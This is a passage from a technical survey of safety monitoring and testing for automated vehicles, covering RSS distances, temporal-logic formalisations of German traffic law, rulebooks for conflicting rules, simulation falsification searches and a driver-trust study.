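Recent work uses RSS more to supervise software while it drives than to grade recorded drivers. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider a car that can hand its trajectory planning, the calculation of its exact movements along a chosen path, to a remote computer over a wireless link. This saves energy and computing power in the car but slows its response, so their system checks the RSS distance with more than one response time.

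Suppose the car responds in 0.5 seconds with its own computer and 0.8 seconds with the remote one, and needs 0.1 seconds to switch back. With the parameters from the CommonRoad study, two cars at 20 m/s need 72 metres between them during remote planning, and 61 metres if the car first has to switch back and then respond. At 80 metres, the situation is safe. At 65 metres, it is what Dehler and colleagues call "guarded". The remote computer may continue planning, but the car's own planner starts running at a low rate so it can take over quickly. Below 61 metres, the car switches back and makes the proper response. Dehler and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real test vehicle, and report that it was safer than existing methods for sharing the work but spent less time using remote planning.

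Test designers can use the rule to make sure a test is fair. One clause in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* requires another vehicle to stay out of the ego vehicle's lane until a moment when the RSS margin is positive. A crash after that can count against the ego vehicle, because the ego vehicle had enough room to avoid it.

Detecting a violation helps only if the car acts on it. Hasuo recommends that a complex controller normally drive and that a simple one take over to carry out the proper response when the RSS condition is about to fail. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a case in which an RSS monitor could not override the driving software. Animals were crossing the road and the monitor requested braking, but the software scored its original plan higher and carried on. It braked too late to prevent collisions. In another test,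 the car hit a pedestrian in the lane when its driving software ran without a monitor, but avoided a collision when RSS supervised the same software.

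## Traffic law and rules that conflict

A driver who keeps the RSS distance can still break the law, for example by speeding or by braking hard for no reason. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned parts of German traffic law into formulas and checked them on recorded motorway traffic.

They first gathered the legal requirements on each topic from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (an international treaty), court decisions and a legal commentary. They then restated each rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it before it was translated into logic. Next, they defined predicates such as "in the same lane", and finally they combined these into a formula.

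### One clause, two formulas

Under Section 4(1) of the StVO, drivers must normally stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and a driver in front must not brake hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues split this clause into two rules.

Their distance rule requires a safe gap to every vehicle ahead in the same lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore it. The rule needs four predicates:

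| Predicate | True if |
|---|---|
| same lane | the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common |
| ahead | the other vehicle's rear bumper is beyond the ego vehicle's front bumper |
| cutting in | the other vehicle is in more than one lane, including the ego vehicle's, and is moving sideways towards the ego vehicle's lane |
| safe | the gap is greater than d |

The safe distance d is the RSS distance without the acceleration during the response time. Maierhofer and colleagues set the response time to 0.3 seconds and the braking rates to 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. For two cars at 30 m/s, this gives 9 + 45 − 42.9 = 11.1 metres. The formula is

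G((same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cutting in ∧ previously ¬cutting in)) → safe).

The condition "cutting in ∧ previously ¬cutting in" is true only at the first sample of a cut-in. Without "previously ¬cutting in", the exemption would last until three seconds after the cut-in ended. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the other car starts to cut in at 10 seconds, leaving a gap of 9 metres. The formula imposes no requirement regarding that car until 13 seconds. If the gap is still 9 metres after that, the ego vehicle violates the rule.

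The braking rule is G ¬(unnecessary braking). The ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily if it is slowing down and one of these conditions holds:

- No vehicle is ahead in its lane, and it slows by more than 2 m/s².
- A vehicle is ahead at a safe distance, and the ego vehicle slows by over 2 m/s² more than that vehicle does.

If the car ahead slows at 3 m/s², the ego vehicle may slow at up to 5 m/s². If the gap is already unsafe, this limit does not apply.

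The printed definition has two mistakes. It uses "if the ego vehicle is slowing down, then" where it needs "and", so every vehicle that is not slowing down would count as braking unnecessarily. The reported results show that the program cannot have worked this way. The other mistake is that any vehicle ahead can satisfy the second condition. If the nearest car is dangerously close and another is cruising 100 metres further on, hard braking counts as unnecessary because of the distant car, although the everyday-language version permits it. Lawyers who approved that version would not have noticed the difference.

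### What counts as a compelling reason

"Compelling reason" is hard to formalise because it is open-ended. A court can decide after the event whether a deer or a mattress on the road justified hard braking, even if nobody had thought of that case before. A formula must list every reason in advance, and each reason must depend on recorded signals. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law is imprecise so that courts can judge cases with little evidence. They consider precise rules workable for automated cars because these cars record their surroundings.

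The formula lists the situations that justify hard braking, and any other hard braking counts as unnecessary. Its predicates refer only to other vehicles, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty road violates the formula but probably not the law. An engineer could add a signal for animals on the road, but the list would still be incomplete.

The paper defines other vague terms with numerical thresholds. "Congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at no more than 10 km/h. Drivers may pass slow traffic on the right at "only slightly higher speed", which means less than 20 km/h faster. A vehicle impedes the traffic flow if it drives at least 54 km/h below the highest speed available to it. The paper calls these values user-defined, and a court could choose others.

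### How many drivers complied

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways, for several seconds each.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| Not impeding the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| No illegal stopping | 100% |
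| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Leaving an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these | 36.6% |

Compliance with the safe-distance rule is surprisingly low, given that the rule requires only 11 metres at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a fifth of the *halber Tacho*. One likely reason is that the required distance grows quickly when a driver closes in on a slower vehicle. A car at 35 m/s behind a lorry at 22 m/s needs 49 metres, so a driver who waits until the last moment to change lanes can easily violate the rule. The response time of 0.3 seconds suits an automated car better than a person, and a longer one could only lower compliance.

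The failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles failed at least one rule, so at most 2% broke more than one. Most drivers who followed too closely were therefore not speeding. Some of the speeding vehicles may have been lorries, for which the rule sets a limit of 80 km/h. The 100% compliance with the emergency-lane rule appears to be vacuous, because the recordings contained no situation that called for an emergency lane.

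These formulas are in metric temporal logic, and the monitor receives only true or false for each predicate, so a driver half a metre short of the safe distance counts the same as one 10 metres short. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same distance rule in STL, with a two-second exemption for cut-ins. STL keeps the margin, so with the yes/no conditions held fixed, the driver with the 9-metre gap gets a robustness of −2.1 metres. Such margins matter most for choosing the least bad manoeuvre when every available one breaks some rule.

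### When every option breaks a rule

Chang and colleagues describe a scooter rider in Austin who fell from the bike lane into the path of an automated Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider. A consistency check would not have revealed this conflict, because many drives satisfy both rules, although none of them starts from that situation.

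A car that treats every rule as strict may stop when rules conflict. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, give the example of a car in a narrow lane that must make way for an ambulance, never cross the double yellow line and keep a minimum clearance from obstacles. If no manoeuvre does all three, the planning software finds no solution and may wait, blocking the ambulance. Wu and Lyu cite news reports of robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin, though conflicting rules may not have been the cause.

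When traffic rules conflict, joining them with "and" gives a formula that every option violates. The formula's robustness is the smallest margin among the rules, whichever rule it comes from, so it can favour the more serious violation. Swerving 1 metre over the line would score −1, while overlapping a pedestrian's position by 0.3 metres would score −0.3 and rank as better.

### Ranking the rules

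Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by ranking the rules. Each rule has a violation score, which is zero if a drive complies and grows with the severity of the violation. In the simplest case, the rules form a single list and one compares drives lexicographically, so the better of two drives is the one with the lower score on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ.

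Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The car can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian at 4 m/s, or swerve 0.8 metres over the centre line.

| Rule, highest priority first | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a pedestrian (impact speed squared) | 16 | 0 |
| Stay on the correct side (metres over the line) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Comfort (sideways acceleration above a limit, m/s²) | 0 | 3 |

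Swerving wins on the first rule. If the car could stop in time, both options would score 0 on that rule, and braking would win on the second. A weighted sum can give a different answer. With weights of 1, 15 and 2, braking scores 16 and swerving scores 18, so the sum favours braking, even though the car then hits the pedestrian.

Rulebooks also allow rules of equal rank and rules that cannot be compared. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If two incomparable rules favour different drives, the rulebook ranks neither drive above the other, and someone has to choose on other grounds.

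Lexicographic comparison can give tiny differences too much weight. Halder and colleagues point out that a drive with scores of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2, because of a difference of 0.001 on the higher rule. They therefore sort violations into steps and compare the step numbers. Their example is a car approaching a broken-down vehicle:

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Combined score |
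|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but stays out of its lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but stays out of its lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. The multipliers are large enough that one step on a higher rule outweighs the worst possible result on all the rules below it.

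Without the steps, the third path would rank above the second because it makes slightly more progress. With them, the two tie on progress and are ranked by the lane rule. The engineer still has to choose where each step ends, and two nearly equal violations on either side of a boundary count as different.

Standard robustness could not distinguish the first two paths because both leave the lane by the same maximum distance. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that also accounts for how long a violation lasts.

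### Nineteen rules in ScenicRules

*ScenicRules*, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, applies a rulebook to automated driving systems in simulation. Fourteen of its 19 rules are STL formulas, covering collisions, road boundaries, distances, speed and reaching the destination. The other five, which concern lane keeping, lane centring and comfort, are quantities to minimise. Some violation scores use a more meaningful quantity than robustness. For a collision with a pedestrian, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains.

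There are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank 19 rules, so Chang and colleagues rank seven groups instead. Their default order is:

1. rules that directly affect people's safety
2. rules on keeping to the road and its layout
3. rules that make traffic safer and smoother
4. rules that make the car predictable to others
5. precautions against foreseeable risks
6. progress and passenger comfort, which form two groups

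The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, half of which include a pedestrian, and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Chang and colleagues tested both a rule-based system that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 variations of each scenario. To calculate the error value, they give each violated rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and divide the total by its maximum, so a value of 1 means the car violated every rule.

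| Scenarios | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, trained | Average error value, rule-based | Average error value, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 97.7% | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

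The violation rates are high partly because a run counts as a violation even if the car breaks only a minor rule, and because the program was searching for violations. Both systems are also simple, so the results show little about commercial automated cars. The error values are more informative. By that measure, the rule-based system did slightly better than the other in common scenarios and much worse in near-accidents, perhaps because it only follows a path it has been given.

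Ranking the rules can distinguish between runs that violate the same number of them. In one scenario, the ego vehicle drives straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. In one run, the ego vehicle failed to yield and crashed, violating the rules on collisions, front clearance and time to collision. In another, it swerved off the drivable area and onto the wrong side of the road. Both runs violated three rules, but the rulebook ranks the crash as worse.

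### Who sets the order, and whether one is enough

Mehdipour and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules. The newer papers also disagree on how to order the rules. For the broken-down vehicle, Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in lane, so the car passes it. *ScenicRules* ranks progress near the bottom, which favours waiting. In a larger test with twelve rules, however, Halder and colleagues rank staying in lane above traffic flow and the schedule.

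Maierhofer and colleagues take their rules from the law but do not derive a ranking from it. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook for judging drives afterwards. Chang and colleagues treat their order as a baseline that users can change. The order for an ambulance on duty might put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and the order for a car with weak brakes might give more weight to precautions. But if users can change the order, a carmaker could choose one that suits its car. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to spare its passengers a large puddle. Under their default order, this was the wrong choice, but it would not be under an order that ranked comfort higher.

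Another option is to learn the order from people. Chang and colleagues asked how well their default order matched human preferences between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios, and found that it matched 81% of the preferences. An individual's judgements typically match the overall preference about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised the match to 86%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the program kept only changes that improved the match, and it apparently measured improvement on the same judgements used for the final score.

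In one of these scenarios, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues solved this by ranking predictability above clearance for that scenario. They also note that a rule could avoid the error by taking into account who caused the violation, so some errors that seem to come from using a fixed order may come from how the rules are written.

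Wu and Lyu object to fixed priority orders because they prevent trade-offs that depend on the situation. Their method keeps a few rules strict, finds the smallest total violation of the others, and then compares the risks of alternatives whose total violation is close to that minimum. In one simulation, a runaway car approaches from behind while the ego vehicle waits at a red light. The smallest violation is to edge into the emergency lane, but moving further in reduces the risk of a crash. A fixed order that ranks avoiding collisions above lane rules would probably lead to the same choice, so this case mainly counts against treating all rules as equally important.

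Their other simulation is harder to handle with a fixed priority order. A pedestrian steps out in front of the car while an ambulance approaches from behind, so braking risks a collision with the ambulance and continuing risks one with the pedestrian. An order with pedestrians at the top would protect the pedestrian from the slightest contact even if that meant a severe crash with the ambulance. Wu and Lyu instead multiply the probability of each collision by its severity and by the other party's vulnerability. They set vulnerability about three times as high for the pedestrian as for the ambulance, a ratio that, like a fixed order, someone has to choose.

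Agreeing on how to rank the rules does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn considers a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying in lane second, followed by traffic flow and comfort. In this example, slowing down makes pedestrians more likely to step out, because they may think the car is letting them cross.

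| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed squared if so | Best option if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | a 0.1% risk of collision is acceptable |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | an impact of 175 is tolerable but 225 is not, and the car must stay in lane |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | no collision is acceptable, and the car must stay in lane |
| Keep speed and move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | no collision is acceptable, but leaving the lane by 1 metre is |

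The probabilities are invented, but any of the four options can be best under the same order of rules. Another problem is that a monitor checking a recording evaluates only what happened. On most such drives nobody steps out, so the monitor gives a perfect score to the driver who kept speed and lane and records a violation for the one who moved over as a precaution.

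## Searching simulations for violations

A recording shows only one drive, but an engineer can rerun a simulation with a pedestrian who steps out earlier or a lead car that brakes harder. Falsification automates this by searching for a simulated run that violates a formula. It works as a loop:

1. Choose values for the scenario's parameters.
2. Simulate the scenario.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting trace.
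4. If the robustness is negative, report the run. Otherwise, an optimiser uses the results so far to choose new values that should lower it.

The loop also stops after a set number of simulations. The optimiser needs only the parameter values and the scores, so the simulated system can be a black box.

### Three runs with a braking lead car

In an invented example, two cars travel at 20 m/s until the lead car brakes to a stop. The ego vehicle's software responds after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The requirement is G[0,10] gap ≥ 2, with the gap in metres. The search may choose an initial gap from 20 to 40 metres and a braking rate for the lead car from 3 to 8 m/s².

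| Run | Initial gap | Lead car's braking | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 4 m/s² | 24 m | +22 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 6 m/s² | 10 m | +8 m |
| 3 | 21 m | 6 m/s² | 1 m | −1 m |

Harder braking lowered the robustness by 14 metres, so the optimiser kept it and tried a shorter gap, which led to a violation. With yes-or-no verdicts, the first two runs would both have passed, and the optimiser would have had no basis for keeping the harder braking.

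For inputs that vary during a run, such as the throttle, the search chooses values at a few moments and the simulator interpolates between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard model of a car with an automatic transmission. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments spread over 50 seconds and the brake at three. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a robustness of +0.42, because the throttle starts to fall after 16.7 seconds. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21.

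### Where the search stalls

An optimiser can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change raises the robustness even though a violation exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common method, sometimes accepts a worse run to escape, but a single search is still unreliable. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* chose test formulas for which simulated annealing found a violation 55% to 90% of the time. At a 55% success rate, one search misses the violation 45% of the time, but five independent searches all miss it only about 2% of the time.

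Regions where robustness stays constant are another obstacle. Gears are whole numbers, so a formula about gear changes can have a robustness of 0.5 over a wide range of throttle settings, which gives the optimiser no information about which change would help. The table compares three search methods, with ten searches for each requirement. It shows how many searches found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those searches needed.

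| Requirement | Random inputs | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| A gear-change requirement | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Another gear-change requirement | 3 (932) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| Low speed at first if engine speed stays low | 10 (74.4) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (3.3) |
| Neural network controller | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) |

FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulations run so far and calculates which input should give the lowest robustness. This is probably why the flat regions caused it little trouble.

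The language model was gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave it the formula, the signal names, earlier results and the moment that determined each robustness value. The model ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six of them the first simulation in every search violated the requirement. It was allowed only 100 simulations per search, compared with 1,500 for the other methods, which may partly explain its failures.

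Much of the language model's advantage came from information about what the numbers meant. When an even smaller model was given only numbered inputs and scores, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a violation of the speed limit, and one search in ten failed. With the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed an average of 1.4, and no search failed. But gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per iteration on the transmission model, so it saves time only if simulations are slow.

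A third obstacle arises when one signal hides another. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example

G[0,30](rpm > 4000 → speed > 20).

The implication has a robustness of max(1000, 30) = 1000 at 3,000 rpm and a speed of 50. If the speed falls to 25, the robustness is still 1000, so it gives the search no indication that the speed is closer to the formula's speed limit.

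Zhang and colleagues address this by working on one condition at a time. Before each simulation, the program picks either the engine-speed or the road-speed condition and tries to lower its robustness. It measures robustness only at moments when the other condition is already false, so making the chosen condition false violates the whole formula. It usually picks the condition whose robustness has fallen by the larger proportion, but occasionally tries the other. A fall from 1,000 to 600 counts as 0.4, whatever the unit. When they rescaled signals in 15 requirements by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, the method's performance hardly changed. The method also outperformed the tool Breach on requirements where scale caused few problems.

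A search can waste simulations on vacuous runs, as happened with the gear changes in the transmission tests. Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest identifying which part of an "or" made the formula true so that the search can target it. Treating the trigger as an input can also help, as it did when the search on the engine controller stalled.

The same problem affects training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes using falsification to train software to steer ships. The paper reports the share of encounters that were not vacuous separately from rule compliance in those encounters. Otherwise, the software could appear to improve simply by meeting fewer ships.

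### Cruise control in the CARLA simulator

In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros connected the then-new RTAMT library to an urban driving simulator built on a game engine. They tested an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The simulation paused after each 0.05-second step while the monitor computed the robustness.

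The main requirement was that the gap exceed the RSS distance. Zapridou and colleagues compared two settings of the controller on similar routes with junctions, stop signs and traffic lights. With the first, the car strongly violated the requirement at the second traffic light, and the violation lasted more than 300 steps, or 15 seconds. The same happened whenever the cars stopped for long. With the second, the car violated the requirement slightly and recovered quickly, so the researchers kept that setting.

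The long violation is odd, because the paper's formula requires only about 2 centimetres between two stationary cars. The cars may have been touching or creeping forward, or the distance measurement may have been wrong. The paper does not give the cause.

Another requirement limited how much faster the lead car could be than the ego vehicle:

lead speed − ego speed < 1.5 m/s, or the lead car is out of range, or the ego vehicle is slowing for a sign or light.

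The ego vehicle violated this formula after stop signs and when lights turned green, because the lead car pulled away first. Zapridou and colleagues did not consider this a fault in the controller. If they are right, the formula's exemption needs to be extended to cover the moments when the ego vehicle starts moving again.

A third requirement, on the ego vehicle's acceleration, held throughout, though sometimes by a small margin. The researchers chose the scenarios and settings themselves and left automatic falsification for future work.

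### Dangerous scenarios from drafted formulas

A search can also look for scenarios that satisfy a formula describing a dangerous situation. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, published by researchers at Huawei in November 2026, presents such a method. A language model drafts the formula from a description such as "the lead vehicle brakes hard", and a program then makes small changes to an existing traffic scene until the formula holds.

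One vehicle is the attacker, which creates the danger, and another is the ego vehicle. The other road users normally keep their original paths. Each clause of the formula has an owner, the only role whose path it may change, and a list of other roles it may read. For a braking lead vehicle, the main clauses are:

| Clause | Owner | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Lead vehicle | brake so hard that the ego vehicle would hit it without reacting |
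| Observation | Lead vehicle | brake at more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 s, which marks when the ego vehicle can notice |
| Response | Ego vehicle | from 0.6 s after that moment, stay behind the lead vehicle without touching it |

Without owners, the program could satisfy the response clause by making the lead vehicle brake less, which would cancel the attack. The program first plans the attack against an ego vehicle that does not react, then fixes the attacker's path and plans the response. When it planned both together, the attacker chased the responding ego vehicle. In 41% of these cut-ins, the attacker would have hit the ego vehicle had it kept to its original path, although the formula required only an unsafe gap. Planning the attack first reduced this to at most 1%.

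The researchers tested the method on CommonRoad and on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. They used 100 cases of each type from each source. Separate programs checked whether each result was dangerous, avoidable and otherwise valid. The table gives the percentage of valid scenarios.

| Method | CommonRoad, cut-in | CommonRoad, braking | nuScenes, cut-in | nuScenes, braking | All |
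|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with owners | 52 | 90 | 69 | 73 | 71 |
| Weighted sum, tuned by hand | 38 | 62 | 63 | 67 | 57 |
| All clauses pooled into one score | 21 | 6 | 29 | 15 | 18 |
| Scoring code by a language model | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Same method without owners | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formulas behind the 71% came from the researchers' own library. When six language models drafted the formulas instead, for a wider range of crash types, only 152 of 698 attempts (22%) were valid. Scoring code written by the same models succeeded in 100 of 698 attempts (14%). In the comparison the researchers had fixed in advance, the formulas' advantage was 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14, so it could be due to chance.

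A type checker, which also rejects attack clauses that already hold in the unedited scene, returned 111 of the 698 first drafts for repair. Repairing them increased the number of valid scenarios they produced from 3 to 15. The whole process produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 crash types from an official US list, but only one scenario for four of those 11.

The researchers then ran two learned motion planners on 100 valid scenarios from each source. Both failed more often than on the unedited scenes, either by causing a collision or by leaving the road area:

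| Planner | nuScenes, unedited | nuScenes, edited | CommonRoad, unedited | CommonRoad, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 3% | 13% |
| Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 4% | 18% |

The default scenarios are mild because the program searches for the smallest change that satisfies the formula. In half of the valid scenarios for the nuScenes braking cases, the ego vehicle needed to brake at only 0.5 m/s² or less. Adding a clause requiring a more severe attack raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 13% to 42% on 64 of these cases.

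Training Diffusion Planner on the default scenarios lowered its failure rate on a set of critical scenarios from 36.8% to 34.0%. When the ego vehicle's example response also had to keep a 1.5-second gap, the rate fell to 26.7%, but the planner made slightly less progress in the unedited scenes. Increasing the gap in the hand-tuned method had a similar effect, so the response the planner learns to imitate matters as much as the attack.

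### Violations, failed searches and the simulator

A violation proves that the simulated system does not satisfy the formula for those parameter values, but someone still has to find out why. The system may be defective, the formula may be wrong (as the cruise control requirement at green lights seems to be), or the scenario may be unfair. In the braking lead car example, a run that started with a gap of 1 metre would violate the two-metre requirement at once, whatever the software did. The Huawei team guarded against unfair scenarios by testing a simple response in all 284 valid scenarios behind their 71% result. An ego vehicle that kept to its original path until it could react, then braked in its lane at no more than 2 m/s², avoided a collision in every one.

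A failed search proves much less. In the speed-limit example, ten searches with random inputs, each of up to 1,500 simulations, found no violation, although holding the accelerator down breaks the limit. If 15,000 independent random runs produce no violation, one can be 95% confident that less than about 0.02% of such inputs cause one. But real drivers do not choose inputs at random, and some hold the accelerator down. A guided search does not support even this estimate, because each run depends on earlier ones.

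Dokhanchi and colleagues accept that failing to find a violation can increase confidence, but point out that no general method can guarantee that such systems are correct. For particular models, reachability analysis can rule out violations by computing every state the model can reach. In 2023 Mehdipour and colleagues called it the most popular verification technique for automated vehicles. Like other verification techniques, it needs a model that accurately represents the system.

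Small modelling errors can change whether a run meets the requirement. In the third run with the braking lead car, a response after 0.9 seconds instead of 1 second would have left a gap of 3 metres and met the requirement. It is more dangerous when a simulated run meets the requirement but the real car would not. The second run passed by 8 metres, but if the real car's worn tyres allowed it to brake at only 4.5 m/s², it would have hit the lead car.

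The CARLA study depended on similar assumptions. The simulator's physics can become inaccurate with time steps longer than 0.1 seconds, so the study used steps of 0.05 seconds. It also used 0.05 seconds as the car's response time, which gives a safe distance of about 14 metres for two cars at 10 m/s. A response time of 0.5 seconds would double that distance to 28 metres.

Engineers can remove some of these assumptions by running the same search with the car's actual control computer or other hardware in the loop, as Dokhanchi and colleagues describe. The Huawei tests gave the planners the positions of surrounding vehicles directly, so the tests could not reveal a crash caused by a camera failing to detect the braking car.

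## Human reactions in recorded driving sessions

In a simulation, the engineer sets how long a driver or a piece of software takes to respond. Researchers have to record people to find out how long they really take and whether a deadline such as four seconds is reasonable. Sheng and colleagues recorded drivers in a driving simulator and used STL to analyse how the drivers' trust in an automated car changed during a drive.

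### From a session to a trace

Nineteen students each completed 16 trials of 180 seconds, 304 in total. In half of the trials, the car drove itself throughout and the controls had no effect. In the other half, the participant could switch to manual driving at any time. Every trial contained four hazards: a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in the lane, a slow cyclist, and an oncoming truck in a neighbouring lane. An alarm normally sounded when the car detected a hazard, but in a quarter of the trials it stayed silent for all four. Half of the trials had working alarms plus one false alarm, either before the first hazard or between the third and fourth.

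Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5, starting at 3, with two buttons on the steering wheel. One button lowered the rating by a level and the other raised it. Pressing both at once switched between automated and manual driving, and the program set trust to 0 during manual driving. Glasses tracked the participants' eyes, and a sensor measured their pulse and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Software recorded everything on one clock, and the researchers reduced each trial to 1,800 rows, one for every 0.1 seconds.

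The invented extract below shows what such a trace can look like, with one row per second. It also includes grip, which a touch sensor in the steering wheel could provide.

| Time (s) | Hazard | Alarm | Trust | Trust change | Eyes on road | Hands on wheel | Time between heartbeats (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | no | off | 3 | 0 | no | no | 0.82 |
| 61 | yes | on | 3 | 0 | no | no | 0.82 |
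| 62 | yes | on | 3 | 0 | yes | no | 0.78 |
| 63 | yes | off | 2 | −1 | yes | yes | 0.75 |
| 64 | yes | off | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | 0.74 |

"Trust change" is the current trust level minus the level one second earlier. It has its own column because plain STL cannot compare values at two different times. The heart data gets a new value only once per beat, on average every 0.81 seconds in the study, so about eight consecutive rows of a full trace share the same value.

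Some signals also need processing that a moving car could not do in time. To find peaks in skin conductance, Sheng and colleagues calculated the average from four seconds before each sample to four seconds after it, and subtracted that average from the sample. This works on a recording, but an online monitor would get each value four seconds late.

### Which signal shows a reaction

In the extract, the driver looks up one second after the alarm and grips the wheel after two, but has not yet steered or braked. Any of these actions could count as the reaction. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* distinguishes physical readiness, such as having both hands back on the wheel, from the first conscious input. Studies usually define the latter as

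steering angle > 2° or brake pedal > 10%.

The review prefers this definition because the time people take to get their hands ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A deadline for grip would therefore show little about whether a driver found the situation difficult.

Steering and pedal sensors are also the best-tested source. Cameras can show whether the driver is looking at the road, but they work badly in poor light or when something blocks the view. The review's text describes signals of visual attention as consistently validated, but its table lists them as still emerging. Heart rate and skin conductance may reveal stress or drowsiness, but movement and other disturbances easily distort them.

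The trust study shows how hard such body signals are to interpret. Pupil size and the number of peaks in skin conductance varied with the simulated weather, but heart-rate variability did not differ significantly between types of alarm. Pupils widen in dim light, so wider pupils in the simulated rain do not necessarily mean that the participants felt stressed. These signals might help explain a late response, but they are poorly suited to defining what counts as a response.

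### Trust after missing and false alarms

Sheng and colleagues used formulas such as

F(hazard ∧ no alarm ∧ F[0,10] trust falls),

which is true if, at some point in the trial, a hazard occurs without an alarm and trust falls within 10 seconds. They used Breach to count the trials that satisfied each formula. They also counted the trials in which the triggering event occurred at all, so the percentages below leave out trials where nothing could have happened.

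| Event | Trials with the event | Trust fell within 10 s | Trust rose within 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard with a missing alarm | 76 | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| Hazard with a working alarm | 228 | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Early false alarm | 76 | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| Late false alarm | 75 | 28.0% | 22.7% |

One late false alarm is missing from the table because the participant accidentally drove off the road and bypassed it.

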